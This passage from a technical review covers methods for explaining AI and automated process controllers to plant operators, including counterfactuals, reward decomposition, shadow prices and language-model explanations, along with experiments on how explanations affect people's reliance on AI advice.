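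A surrogate can also predict a controller's actions well without resembling its internal workings. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) built surrogates from cause-and-effect graphs. In four simulated tasks, the graphs predicted 86% to 91% of the controllers' actions, and they beat a decision tree in three of the tasks. The test included only moments for which the graph had found a cause of the action. Zhang and colleagues say the graphs should match a controller's behavior but don't recover its internal reasoning.

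### What would have produced a different output?

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different output. For example, at 85 degrees the valve would have opened to 32%. This answers an operator who asks why the setting is 42% rather than 32%, and the operator doesn't need to know a baseline. Software finds such an explanation by searching for the smallest change in the inputs that produces the alternative output.

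There is usually more than one such change. The valve would also have opened to 32% if the pressure had been 1.4 bar, and which change counts as smaller depends on how the software weighs a degree against a bar. Some changes may also be impossible in the plant. A tank at 90 degrees might never be at 1.4 bar, and cooling it to 85 degrees would probably lower the pressure too. If the pressure fell to 3.2 bar, the valve would open to 31%, not 32%.

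Engineers can feed the altered inputs to the controller to confirm that its output changes as stated, and they can check the plant's records for similar conditions. The first check is almost automatic, but the second matters more to operators because they learn little from a condition that can't occur.

Counterfactuals can also change the action instead of the inputs. In Kim, Chen and colleagues' *TalkToAgent* (2025), a user can ask what would happen if a trained controller behaved more cautiously. The system then simulates a version that moves only part of the way toward each new setting:

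new setting = previous setting + α × (controller's setting − previous setting)

With α at 0.3, a valve at 20% would move to 26.6% instead of 42%. Kim and colleagues tested the system on four connected water tanks. When they asked about behavior opposite to the controller's, the simulation showed that it would remove a brief wrong-way movement in one tank's level but worsen the same problem in another. This answer would help an operator who is tempted to intervene, but getting it requires a simulator of the plant.

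### Consequences and rewards

With a simulator, software can also explain an action by forecasting what would happen without it. Suppose an automatic shutdown, or trip, occurs at 110 degrees, and the tank would heat up from 90 degrees by five degrees a minute if the valve stayed at 20%. The screen could then show "Trip limit reached in four minutes otherwise," which uses only terms the operator already knows.

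A forecast is only as accurate as the plant model behind it. If the cooling jacket is fouled and the tank is heating up by ten degrees a minute, faster than the model predicts, the operator has only two minutes to respond. Engineers can compare past forecasts with the plant's records, but the controller usually acts to prevent the event it warns about, so they seldom find out what would have happened otherwise. They have to rely on forecasts of ordinary changes and simulations of rare ones.

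A forecast shows what will happen but not why the controller prefers it. For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, *reward decomposition* can help. Such a controller chooses actions for their expected total reward, Q, which software can divide into parts:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ ]

In this formula, s is the current state, a is the action, and E is the average over possible futures. Each rₜ,ₖ is the reward at time t for objective k, such as holding the temperature or avoiding valve wear. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less.

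The valve formula has no reward, but suppose a trained controller were choosing between the same settings. Opening to 42% might have an expected score of −3 for temperature errors and −2 for valve movement, while opening to 32% might score −9 and −1. The operator would see that the controller chose 42% because the smaller temperature errors outweighed the extra wear. To interpret the scores, they would need to know what the designers rewarded and how heavily. For their water tanks, Kim and colleagues gave errors in the controlled levels a weight of 100 and changes in the pumps a weight of 1.

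Operators would also need to know the controller's time horizon. The water-tank controller used a discount factor of 0.9 and acted every 20 seconds, so an error ten minutes away counted about 4% as much as an immediate one. An operator worried about the next hour would learn almost nothing from the controller's decomposed reward.

### Controllers that plan ahead

In model predictive control, the forecast is part of the reason for an action. The controller searches for the plan that best meets its objective within the plant's limits, carries out only the first step, then plans again.

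Attributing a controller's action to current readings can miss the reason for it when the controller acts on a forecast. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22 degrees with an upper limit of 25. The controller starts cooling because it predicts that sunshine will raise the temperature to 28 degrees, so the current temperature does not explain the action.

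Their method combines three kinds of evidence:

- a map of which variables physically raise or lower others
- figures from the optimizer that show which limits are shaping the plan
- patterns in past data that link causes to delayed effects

The new method tries possible reasons in a fixed order, starting with safety limits, and chooses the first that the evidence supports. To check the choice, it solves the control problem again and sees whether the controlled system would have broken the limit without the action. A language model then writes up the result. When a greenhouse controller turned on the heating at 05:30, LIME's explanation was that it was cold inside and out. The new method's explanation was that, without heating, the temperature would fall to 17.5 degrees by 10:30, below the minimum of 18.

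Naagarajan and colleagues scored explanations from 0 to 1 by how well they matched causes that people had identified. Their method scored 0.478 for the greenhouse, while LIME scored 0.311. For a building's heating and cooling, the scores were 0.394 and 0.225. For a chemical plant, the closest case to the reactor, they were 0.406 and 0.356, a much smaller advantage. The method's score rose to about 0.88 after two or three days of calibration for a particular application. This suggests plants would have to set aside time for this calibration, since a score below 0.5 is too low for safety decisions. The method also needs access to the optimization problem, so it can't yet explain an opaque neural network.

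Industrial controllers often have an additional optimizer that looks for the most profitable steady operating point. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, describe plant staff searching through large tables to find out why the optimizer is cutting the feed rate. If they can't find a satisfactory answer, they may switch off the whole controller.

Siang and O'Connor's explanation starts from *shadow prices*. When the plant is running at a limit, the limit's shadow price is how much the optimizer's cost would change if the limit moved by one unit. The price of limit j is a sum with one term for each adjustable input i, such as a valve or a pump, that still has room to move:

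λⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢ [G⁻¹]ᵢⱼ

The cost of moving input i is cᵢ, and G is a table of how far each input eventually moves each limited variable. In one example, a shadow price of about −56 is the sum of −81 from one input and +25 from another, so the first input is holding the plant at that limit. The method then matches each limit with a single input.

This gives operators statements such as "The steam valve is holding product purity at its limit." Siang and O'Connor applied the method to 200 days of data from a controller with 30 inputs and 63 controlled variables. Each input's three most common states, such as holding a particular limit, covered over 99% of the observations, so a screen could highlight the rare exceptions. For example, if the steam valve switched from holding purity to holding the pressure drop across a distillation column, the column might be flooding. The method has no accuracy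 score because there is no agreed set of correct matches.

### Safe ranges and competing options

Operators may not need to know why a controller set a valve to 42% if they can see which other settings would be safe. Software can use a plant model to simulate every valve position and color-code the results. For example, positions below 30% might lead to a trip and those above 60% might stop the reaction, with a safe band in between. Researchers have built a heat map based on this idea for air traffic controllers.

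The operator needs to know how long each setting has to stay safe, and what the simulation assumes about the feed and the cooling water. Engineers can test the display by counting the unsafe settings it shows as safe and the safe settings it shows as unsafe. A single accuracy figure would combine these two kinds of error, and the first is usually far more dangerous.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change. Decision aids usually recommend one option and then justify it, which gives people little reason to consider alternatives. In what he calls "evaluative AI", the person decides which options or hypotheses to examine, and the system provides evidence for and against each, without pushing a recommendation. At the reactor, the screen might look like this:

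| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Open to 42% | The main thermometer reads 90 degrees, and the pressure has risen | A second thermometer reads 85 degrees |
| Open to 32% | This is the formula's setting for 85 degrees | It may be too little cooling if the main thermometer is right |
| Stay at 20% | There is no risk of overcooling | If the main thermometer is right, the tank will trip in four minutes |

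Statisticians can measure the strength of such evidence by how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than another. Suppose the two thermometers would disagree this much 60% of the time if the main one had drifted, but only 5% of the time otherwise. The disagreement then multiplies the odds of drift by 12. Prior odds of 1 to 20 would become 12 to 20, a probability of about 38%. Engineers can check figures like these against records of past faults if the plant has had enough of them.

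The main objection to evaluative AI is that weighing three options takes longer than judging one. It is also better suited to systems that give advice than to systems that have already acted, such as by moving a valve. It fits grid control rooms, where the GridOptions tool offers operators several remedies and they often have more time to decide. In both cases, someone still has to choose which evidence to show, and omissions from a table can influence a tired operator's decision.

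### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn any of these results into ordinary sentences. Readers then need less training in statistics, but the model can introduce errors of its own. If a surrogate were right in 90% of cases and the text described the surrogate correctly in 95%, both would be right in about 86% of cases, assuming independent errors.

Tests often cover only part of this chain. Kim and colleagues asked *TalkToAgent* 90 questions, and with a few examples in its instructions it chose the right type of explanation 97.5% of the time. That is good evidence that questions reach the right calculation, but it doesn't measure how often the resulting text is correct, which Kim and colleagues judged only by examining examples. The pendulum experiment shows that summaries can add details. GPT-5.2's summary mentions the controller pushing "right or left", but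 the rules it was summarizing contain only positive and negative forces.

Designers can avoid this problem by using fixed phrases. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the control tower at Alicante Airport in Spain that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. Its short explanations give the expected time on the runway and any change in the order. Controllers should be able to absorb them in under ten seconds, and can click for details that take up to a minute.

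When a language model explains its own decisions, as it might when advising an operator, one test is whether the explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) ran this test with other language models as the readers. Explanations improved the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, so the explanations do contain some information about the model's behavior. Very weak models gave less faithful explanations, but above a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not consistently more faithful.

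*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its answer. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit such explanations. For example, removing a comma from a question can unexpectedly change the answer, so a test that edits the question may be measuring the model's erratic behavior rather than the faithfulness of its explanation.

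These findings are compatible because an explanation can help people predict a model without describing its computation. But operators can't treat such an explanation as a record of why the model acted. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns users against unwarranted trust in self-explanations, even from models trained to give faithful ones. Fluent text can also persuade operators when it is wrong, which makes this warning more important.

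### Stability

If conditions barely change, an explanation usually shouldn't change much either. Engineers measure this with a ratio:

L = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

E(x) is the explanation for inputs x, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs. A large L means a tiny change in the inputs can greatly alter the explanation. The valve formula does well on this test, since an extra tenth of a degree adds only 0.2 points to the credit for temperature.

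The shadow-price method can be less stable. In Siang and O'Connor's two-input example, the matches between inputs and limits swap when one cost passes through zero, even if the optimizer's targets stay the same. An operator would see a new explanation for unchanged behavior and might look for a fault that doesn't exist.

Some controllers, however, change their output abruptly. If a controller opens a second valve at exactly 90 degrees, its explanation should differ between 89.9 and 90.1 degrees. A test that rewards only stability would favor methods that hide this jump, even though operators need to know about it. A better test compares jumps in the explanation with jumps in the controller's output.

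### When the useful explanation is the unfaithful one

"Trip limit reached in four minutes otherwise" is true of the plant and may be the most useful explanation of the 42% valve opening. But it misdescribes how the controller calculated that opening, because the valve formula uses the current temperature and pressure and contains no forecast.

This matters when something happens that only the forecast takes into account. If the cooling-water pump slows down, the forecast might drop from four minutes to one, and an operator who thought the controller was acting on the forecast would expect the valve to open further. But the formula would leave the valve at 42% until the temperature or pressure changed. A screen could prevent this misunderstanding by showing the controller's inputs separately from the plant model's predictions.

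Faithful explanations can be just as unhelpful. Qian and colleagues' decision trees for Atari games check conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A neural network extracted these features from the screen, and they have no names a player would recognize. For simple linear plants, engineers can copy a model predictive controller exactly by calculating all its decisions in advance and storing them in a look-up table. According to *ExAMPC* (2025), such tables often take up a lot of memory and don't suit nonlinear control. Although exact, such a table would be no more useful to an operator than a printout of a network's weights.

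Different studies use the word "faithfulness" to mean different things. Naagarajan and colleagues use it to mean how closely an explanation reproduces the observations supplied to it. By that measure, their method scored 0.31 in the greenhouse, while a simpler method scored 1.0. An explanation based on tomorrow's weather scores poorly on this measure, even if the weather is the true reason for the action. Buyers comparing two products on faithfulness would need to ask what each supplier had measured.

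### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that no explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful to it. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when.

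She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful, well-organized variables, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model with a few if-then rules about age, sex and past offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Her argument should apply well to many plants, where the inputs are named quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow. The moon-landing results give it some support, because logistic regression kept 99.1% of the PPO controller's score. If a readable imitation performs that well, engineers could install it in place of the neural network and would not need post hoc explanations. Saulières also lists 54 works on controllers that are readable from the start and 34 that build readable surrogates, although at least eight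 of the 54 had other aims, such as better performance.

A good readable model may not exist or may be hard to find. In the same row of the table, the decision tree kept only 81.8% of the score, and no surrogate came close to matching the DQN controller. But these surrogates imitated existing controllers, and engineers might do better by training a readable controller directly.

Another reply is that an explanation can be entirely true without being complete. The statement "At 85 degrees, the valve would have opened to 32%" is exactly right about the controller but can't replace the controller. Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary applies to surrogates, which try to reproduce all or part of the model. The argument is weaker against a counterfactual that answers one question.

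A model that an engineer can read may still be hard for an operator to understand. Siang and O'Connor's optimizer consists of ordinary linear equations that anyone may inspect, yet plant staff struggle to understand its decisions because dozens of variables interact. The optimizer would have satisfied Rudin's rule, but operators need further explanation.

Her argument therefore works best as a rule for engineers choosing a controller. They should look for a readable one first and accept an opaque one only with evidence that it performs better. If they find a formula as simple as the valve's, the operator can check its output by hand in a few seconds.

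### From the controller to the operator

Technical tests can reject false explanations, but they can't show whether a true one improves an operator's decisions. Researchers have tried substitutes for operators. The pendulum study describes an imaginary engineer working through its explanations, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses language models as readers. Neither study tests whether explanations help an operator who also has thirty alarms to deal with.

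Experts who assessed Naagarajan and colleagues' explanations gave them an average of 3.08 out of 5 for usefulness. Their agreement about accuracy was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers leave studies of operators' performance to future work.

Suppose the reactor's thermometer has drifted and reads 90 degrees when the tank is at 80. The attribution of +20 to temperature still passes the deletion test, and the counterfactual still describes the controller correctly. But the valve should be 22% open, and at 42% it is cooling the tank too much. One operator may see "+20 for temperature" and check the thermometer, while another may take it as confirmation that the tank is hot.

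## Laboratory experiments with people who are not professional operators

Experiments can show whether people check an explanation or simply take it as confirmation of the AI's advice. Researchers usually run them with students or volunteers, who are easy to recruit and can receive wrong advice without endangering anyone. In a working plant, wrong advice is rare and nobody wants to introduce more deliberately, so it is hard to observe how an explanation changes people's response to wrong advice.

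### Two measures of reliance

In a typical experiment, a person gives an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then has a chance to change the answer. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues proposed two ways of scoring this in *Should I Follow AI-Based Advice?* (2022), and newer experiments have adopted them. Both use only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right:

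- **Correct-switch rate:** among cases where the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer. Papers call this RAIR.
- **Hold-out rate:** among cases where the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer. Papers call this RSR.

Suppose people make 200 decisions with a system that is right in 160 of them:

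| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

The correct-switch rate is 30/40, or 75%, and the hold-out rate is 5/20, or 25%. Accuracy rises from 140 right answers to 155, even though people switch from a right answer to a wrong one 15 times. They would have been right 160 times if they had accepted all the advice. As in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, total accuracy does not show how people treat wrong advice.

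The hold-out rate is hard to estimate accurately because only 20 of the 200 cases here count toward it. With a system that was right 99% of the time, researchers would need thousands of decisions, so they choose tasks on which the AI is wrong much more often, typically 30% or 40% of the time in the experiments below.

### Explanations without content

The worry that explanations persuade people without informing them is older than explainable AI. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to cut in line at a photocopier. When the favor was small, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. The empty reason stopped working when the favor was larger, which suggests that people look at reasons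 more carefully when more is at stake.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people used a nutrition recommender that gave no explanation, a real one or an empty one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, although with such small groups the study could easily have missed a difference. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) stated that studies with human participants cast doubt on explanation methods, particularly when the AI is wrong.

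Some newer experiments find that explanations do very little to persuade people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation or with none. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence (p = .652) or in how much they said they relied on the AI (p = .40). Participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was higher, so they were paying attention to its output.

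*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole task with 48 participants, in which people agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them (p = .305). The reported statistics are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The measure combines agreement with right and wrong advice, so it could miss an improvement in people's ability to tell them apart.

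People may like explanations that don't affect their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype whose users welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at that part of the screen. But the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt. Asking these users whether the explanations helped would have greatly overstated the effect on their decisions.

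### Fluent text against a confidence figure

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, which was either a few sentences from a language model or a heat map of the image.

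The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation (p = .010), even though their accuracy did not improve.

The second experiment compared forms of support. A hundred students in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles, and in the four groups with AI support, the AI's answer was right on six and wrong on four. One group worked without AI. Its accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 53.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer. The other groups saw something extra:

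| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Caught errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation in sentences | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Heat map | – | – | 55.0% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

"Caught errors" means that the student chose the right solution when the AI's answer was wrong. This differs from the hold-out rate because students didn't record a first answer and may not have known the solution. Each group saw 80 wrong answers in total, so the percentages mean that the group shown sentences caught 13 errors and the group shown probabilities caught 30. But the group shown probabilities also followed 10 fewer of the 120 correct answers.

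This evidence for showing a confidence figure instead of a fluent explanation is suggestive but not strong. The first version of the paper gave p < .001 for differences in error-catching across conditions, but the test statistic was the same as the one for accuracy, a comparison that also included the students without AI. The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives p = .055, just short of the usual .05 standard. If the forms of support were equally good, differences at least this large would turn up by chance in about one experiment in 18.

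The revised version also shows that the groups had different errors to catch. The sentences came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. Cohen and colleagues chose a separate set of puzzles for each model so that each would get four wrong. DCNet often spread its probability over several options, which may have warned students that its answer was doubtful. Because the model changed along with the form of the explanation, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the form.

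In a third experiment, eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was wrong on four. Students who saw a language model's explanation in sentences were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. They also caught 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% in the answer-only group and 35.0% in the probability group. The first version again reported the same test statistic for error-catching and accuracy, so it is unclear how reliable the error-catching result is.

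The experiments differed in several ways. Cohen and colleagues point out that written reasons suit a written problem better than a visual one. The probabilities were also less useful, because ChatGPT-5, which supplied them, often gave wrong answers a very high probability. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the model to justify the best option, but for the logic questions they asked for a sentence or two on each of the four options. Students may have caught more errors because they could compare the case for each option, much as Miller proposes in evaluative AI.

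Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the decisions would have been if the system had decided the clear cases itself. They accepted DCNet's answer when the probability of its top option was more than 10 percentage points above that of the second, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy was 69.5%, higher than for either the students or the AI alone. The calculation reused the answers of 20 students who had seen the probabilities, so the result needs testing in a new trial. But it supports the idea that a confidence figure may be most useful for deciding which outputs a person should examine.

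### Asking a chatbot about drone alerts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested explanations for a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but the researchers don't describe them as drone pilots or security staff.

All participants reviewed the same 20 alerts after the fact, and the system was right about 14 of them. One group saw only its verdict. A second group could explore a dashboard of feature attributions, counterfactuals and other explanations. The third could ask a chatbot, which drew on the same calculations and answered in sentences. The researchers included wrong verdicts with high confidence scores and correct verdicts with low ones, so participants couldn't succeed just by following the score.

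| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct-switch rate | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Hold-out rate | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate overall but also more likely to accept the system's wrong verdicts. Accuracy rose because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Accepting every verdict without thinking about the alerts would have given 70% accuracy, about the same as chatbot users achieved. Average trust ratings were almost the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23), so a designer looking only at these ratings would not have noticed any difference in how people used the two.

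The evidence that the chatbot is worse than the dashboard is weak. Each participant's hold-out rate is based on at most six alerts, and each group had only 19 people. The averages and spreads that Nguyen and colleagues report give the 18-point gap between the two interfaces a 95% interval of roughly −7 to 43 points. The fall from 57% without explanations to 11% with the chatbot is much clearer, with an interval of about 21 to 71 points. The paper's test statistic for the hold-out rate, 38.26, is too large for 57 individual scores with these averages, which would give about 10. A value of 10 would still be significant across the three groups, but the printed figure overstates the precision.

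*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted security alerts with four kinds of explanation in turn. The analysts were professionals, but they did not run physical processes. Participants were right 65% of the time with a confidence display, 71% with text, 78% with counterfactuals, and 82% with a confidence display that could expand to show the reasons.

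These results favor detail that people can open when they want it. Novices tended to accept the text uncritically, while professionals preferred explanations they could manipulate. However, each person handled only four alerts with each kind of explanation, and the study had no condition without an explanation. Rajhans, who works for the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, recommends larger field studies before generalizing from the numbers.

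### A simulated formaldehyde plant

The experiment with the setting most like the reactor used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Managing the unexpected* is one of several papers about it. Ninety-two volunteers with a mean age of 25, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were divided into four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI support as well. Comparing the last two groups therefore isolates the effect of the AI support.

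The support system used a probabilistic model that engineers had built from the plant's physical equations, and reinforcement learning chose exact settings within the range that this model recommended. On the screen, participants saw the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, report the average time people took to switch the affected control to manual:

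| Scenario | Without AI support | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Cooling fault with a flood of alarms | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The first two differences were highly significant, but the third was not (p = .14). *Managing the unexpected* reports the same pattern for overall performance. The group with AI support did better in both of the simpler scenarios, but in the alarm flood the only significant difference was that it acknowledged more alarms. A benefit would be most useful to a plant in an alarm flood, and the experiment did not find a moderate one there, though with about 21 people in each group it could have missed it.

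Participants with AI support reacted faster, but they may have understood less. The researchers asked participants during each scenario about the state of the plant and what would happen next, and those with AI support scored significantly lower. The groups' ratings of their own awareness afterward didn't differ significantly. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, report increased situation awareness from the same experiment, with 47 participants. The questions asked during the scenarios deserve more weight than self-ratings because they test what people know. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report reduced workload in their abstract, but their overall workload score didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .59), and only frustration was clearly lower with AI support.

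Some participants hardly used the AI. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes many people who preferred the on-screen procedures and others who turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Those who followed both the procedures and the AI sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI. An explanation of why the AI had left out steps from the standard procedure might have prevented this, since the missing steps were the difference these people had noticed.

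These results don't isolate the effect of explanations, because the support system also detected faults early and recommended actions, and the comparison group had none of this help. The researchers also don't describe giving participants a deliberately wrong diagnosis, although the first remedy in the alarm-flood scenario could not fix the fault. The experiment is good evidence that AI support can speed up the response to simple faults, but it can't show whether people would have noticed bad advice.

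### Pooled results

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) found that people who received AI advice with explanations performed better than people without AI. They did not perform better than people who received the advice without explanations, so the benefit seems to come from the advice.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Explanations made no significant difference to this gap. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

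Some explanations can be useful even when the average effect is near zero. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, explanatory sentences seemed to make errors harder to catch in one task and easier to catch in another, and an average over both tasks would hide this. It is therefore more useful to ask which explanations help people notice mistakes.

### When people can check an explanation

To catch an error, a person has to check the output, and the check has to reveal the error. An explanation can affect both steps, and it can push them in opposite directions:

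share of errors caught = share of wrong outputs checked × share of those checks that reveal the error

Explanations can either help or hinder people in catching errors, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that without explanations people check half of the wrong outputs, and 40% of the checks reveal the error, so they catch 20% of the errors. With an explanation that reassures people but doesn't help them check, they might check only 20% of the wrong outputs and catch 8%. If the explanation was just as reassuring but named the instrument to look at, 90% of checks might succeed, and people would catch 18%. If it also prompted them to check half of the wrong outputs, they would catch 45%.

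Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the AI's answer. The two tasks in Cohen and colleagues' work fit this view well. A student can check a claim about an argument against the passage on the page. To check a verbal account of a visual puzzle, the student has to turn the words back into shapes and rules, which may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle. At the reactor, an operator with a second thermometer can easily check the statement "The main thermometer reads 90 degrees", but can't easily check "The pattern resembles an early runaway" unless the screen also identifies the readings that make up the pattern.

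In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This finding covers changes of mind in general, so it is only indirect evidence that people caught more errors.

The effort of checking an AI's answer also affects over-reliance. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (Stanford HAI, 2023) reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues could reduce wrong decisions by changing how much effort it took to engage with explanations and how much people gained from doing so. In their maze tasks, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's route much easier to check. Explanations added little on easy mazes because people could check the answer without help.

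Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which includes asking people for their own decision before they see the AI's. This reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations alone did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. On the reactor's screen, the operator might have to enter an expected valve setting before seeing the 65%. If the operator entered 45%, the system could explain the difference. This step takes time, so it suits advisory systems best, as evaluative AI does.

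Choosing what people look at can also make checking easier. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected a simulated agent in a small grid world and then judged whether an update had improved it. They tended to assume that it had. They judged more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in a situation where their scores differed most, especially when the update had made the agent worse. A plant could show operators a similar comparison after a software update, when they have plenty of time to study it.

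### What carries over to trained operators

Trained operators know the process, which should give them an important advantage over students in checking explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people with AI improves performance when the people are better than the AI, which gives some reason for optimism about faults that operators recognize but the model doesn't detect.

Other differences make the laboratory results look too favorable. Students who meet an error in every third alert have good reason to stay suspicious. If a controller is wrong once in a thousand outputs, an operator may go for weeks without seeing a mistake and have little reason to check. Most of the experiments also gave people one problem at a time. Rajhans's participants took 4.5 seconds longer per alert with counterfactual explanations than with text, and found the counterfactuals more tiring.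 Over thirty alarms, that adds up to two and a quarter minutes, more than the reactor's operator has. The formaldehyde plant experiment, which included an alarm flood, came closest to these conditions, and its AI support had little measurable effect.

The exact percentages from these experiments probably won't transfer to a control room. The gap between how informed people feel and how well they catch errors is more likely to transfer, since it appeared in different tasks and doesn't depend on participants being unfamiliar with the process. A plant choosing between two explanations should insert faults in its own simulator and count how many its operators catch with each, as researchers have begun to do in trials with licensed staff. The test should also include enough correct outputs to measure how often each explanation leads operators to reject them.

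## Simulator and on-site studies with professional operators

Some of the most realistic trials used a full-scope simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which reproduces the controls and behavior of an entire nuclear plant. In three experiments there, licensed crews used displays that differed in how much they showed of what the plant's automation was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report that showing more helped in the first two experiments but not in the third. The third result matters most here because that experiment was the closest to work with an AI control system.

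The automation in these experiments followed control rules and procedures that engineers had written. The experiments therefore tested transparency in the broad control-room sense, and they can't show whether explanations of an opaque learned model would help.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of a plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes five kinds. Interlocks block unsafe actions, controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure, limitations and protections keep values within set bounds, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. These devices can hide a fault even when they work correctly. For example, if a controller opens a valve further to make up for a small leak, the level on the screen stays normal.

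With the traditional displays, crews had to infer what automatic devices were doing from the state of the plant. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to each component, and crews could open further displays to follow controllers and programs in detail. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), crews with the transparent displays responded faster to minor and major upsets. They also noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals, such as completing a start-up sequence, and rated the work as less complex.

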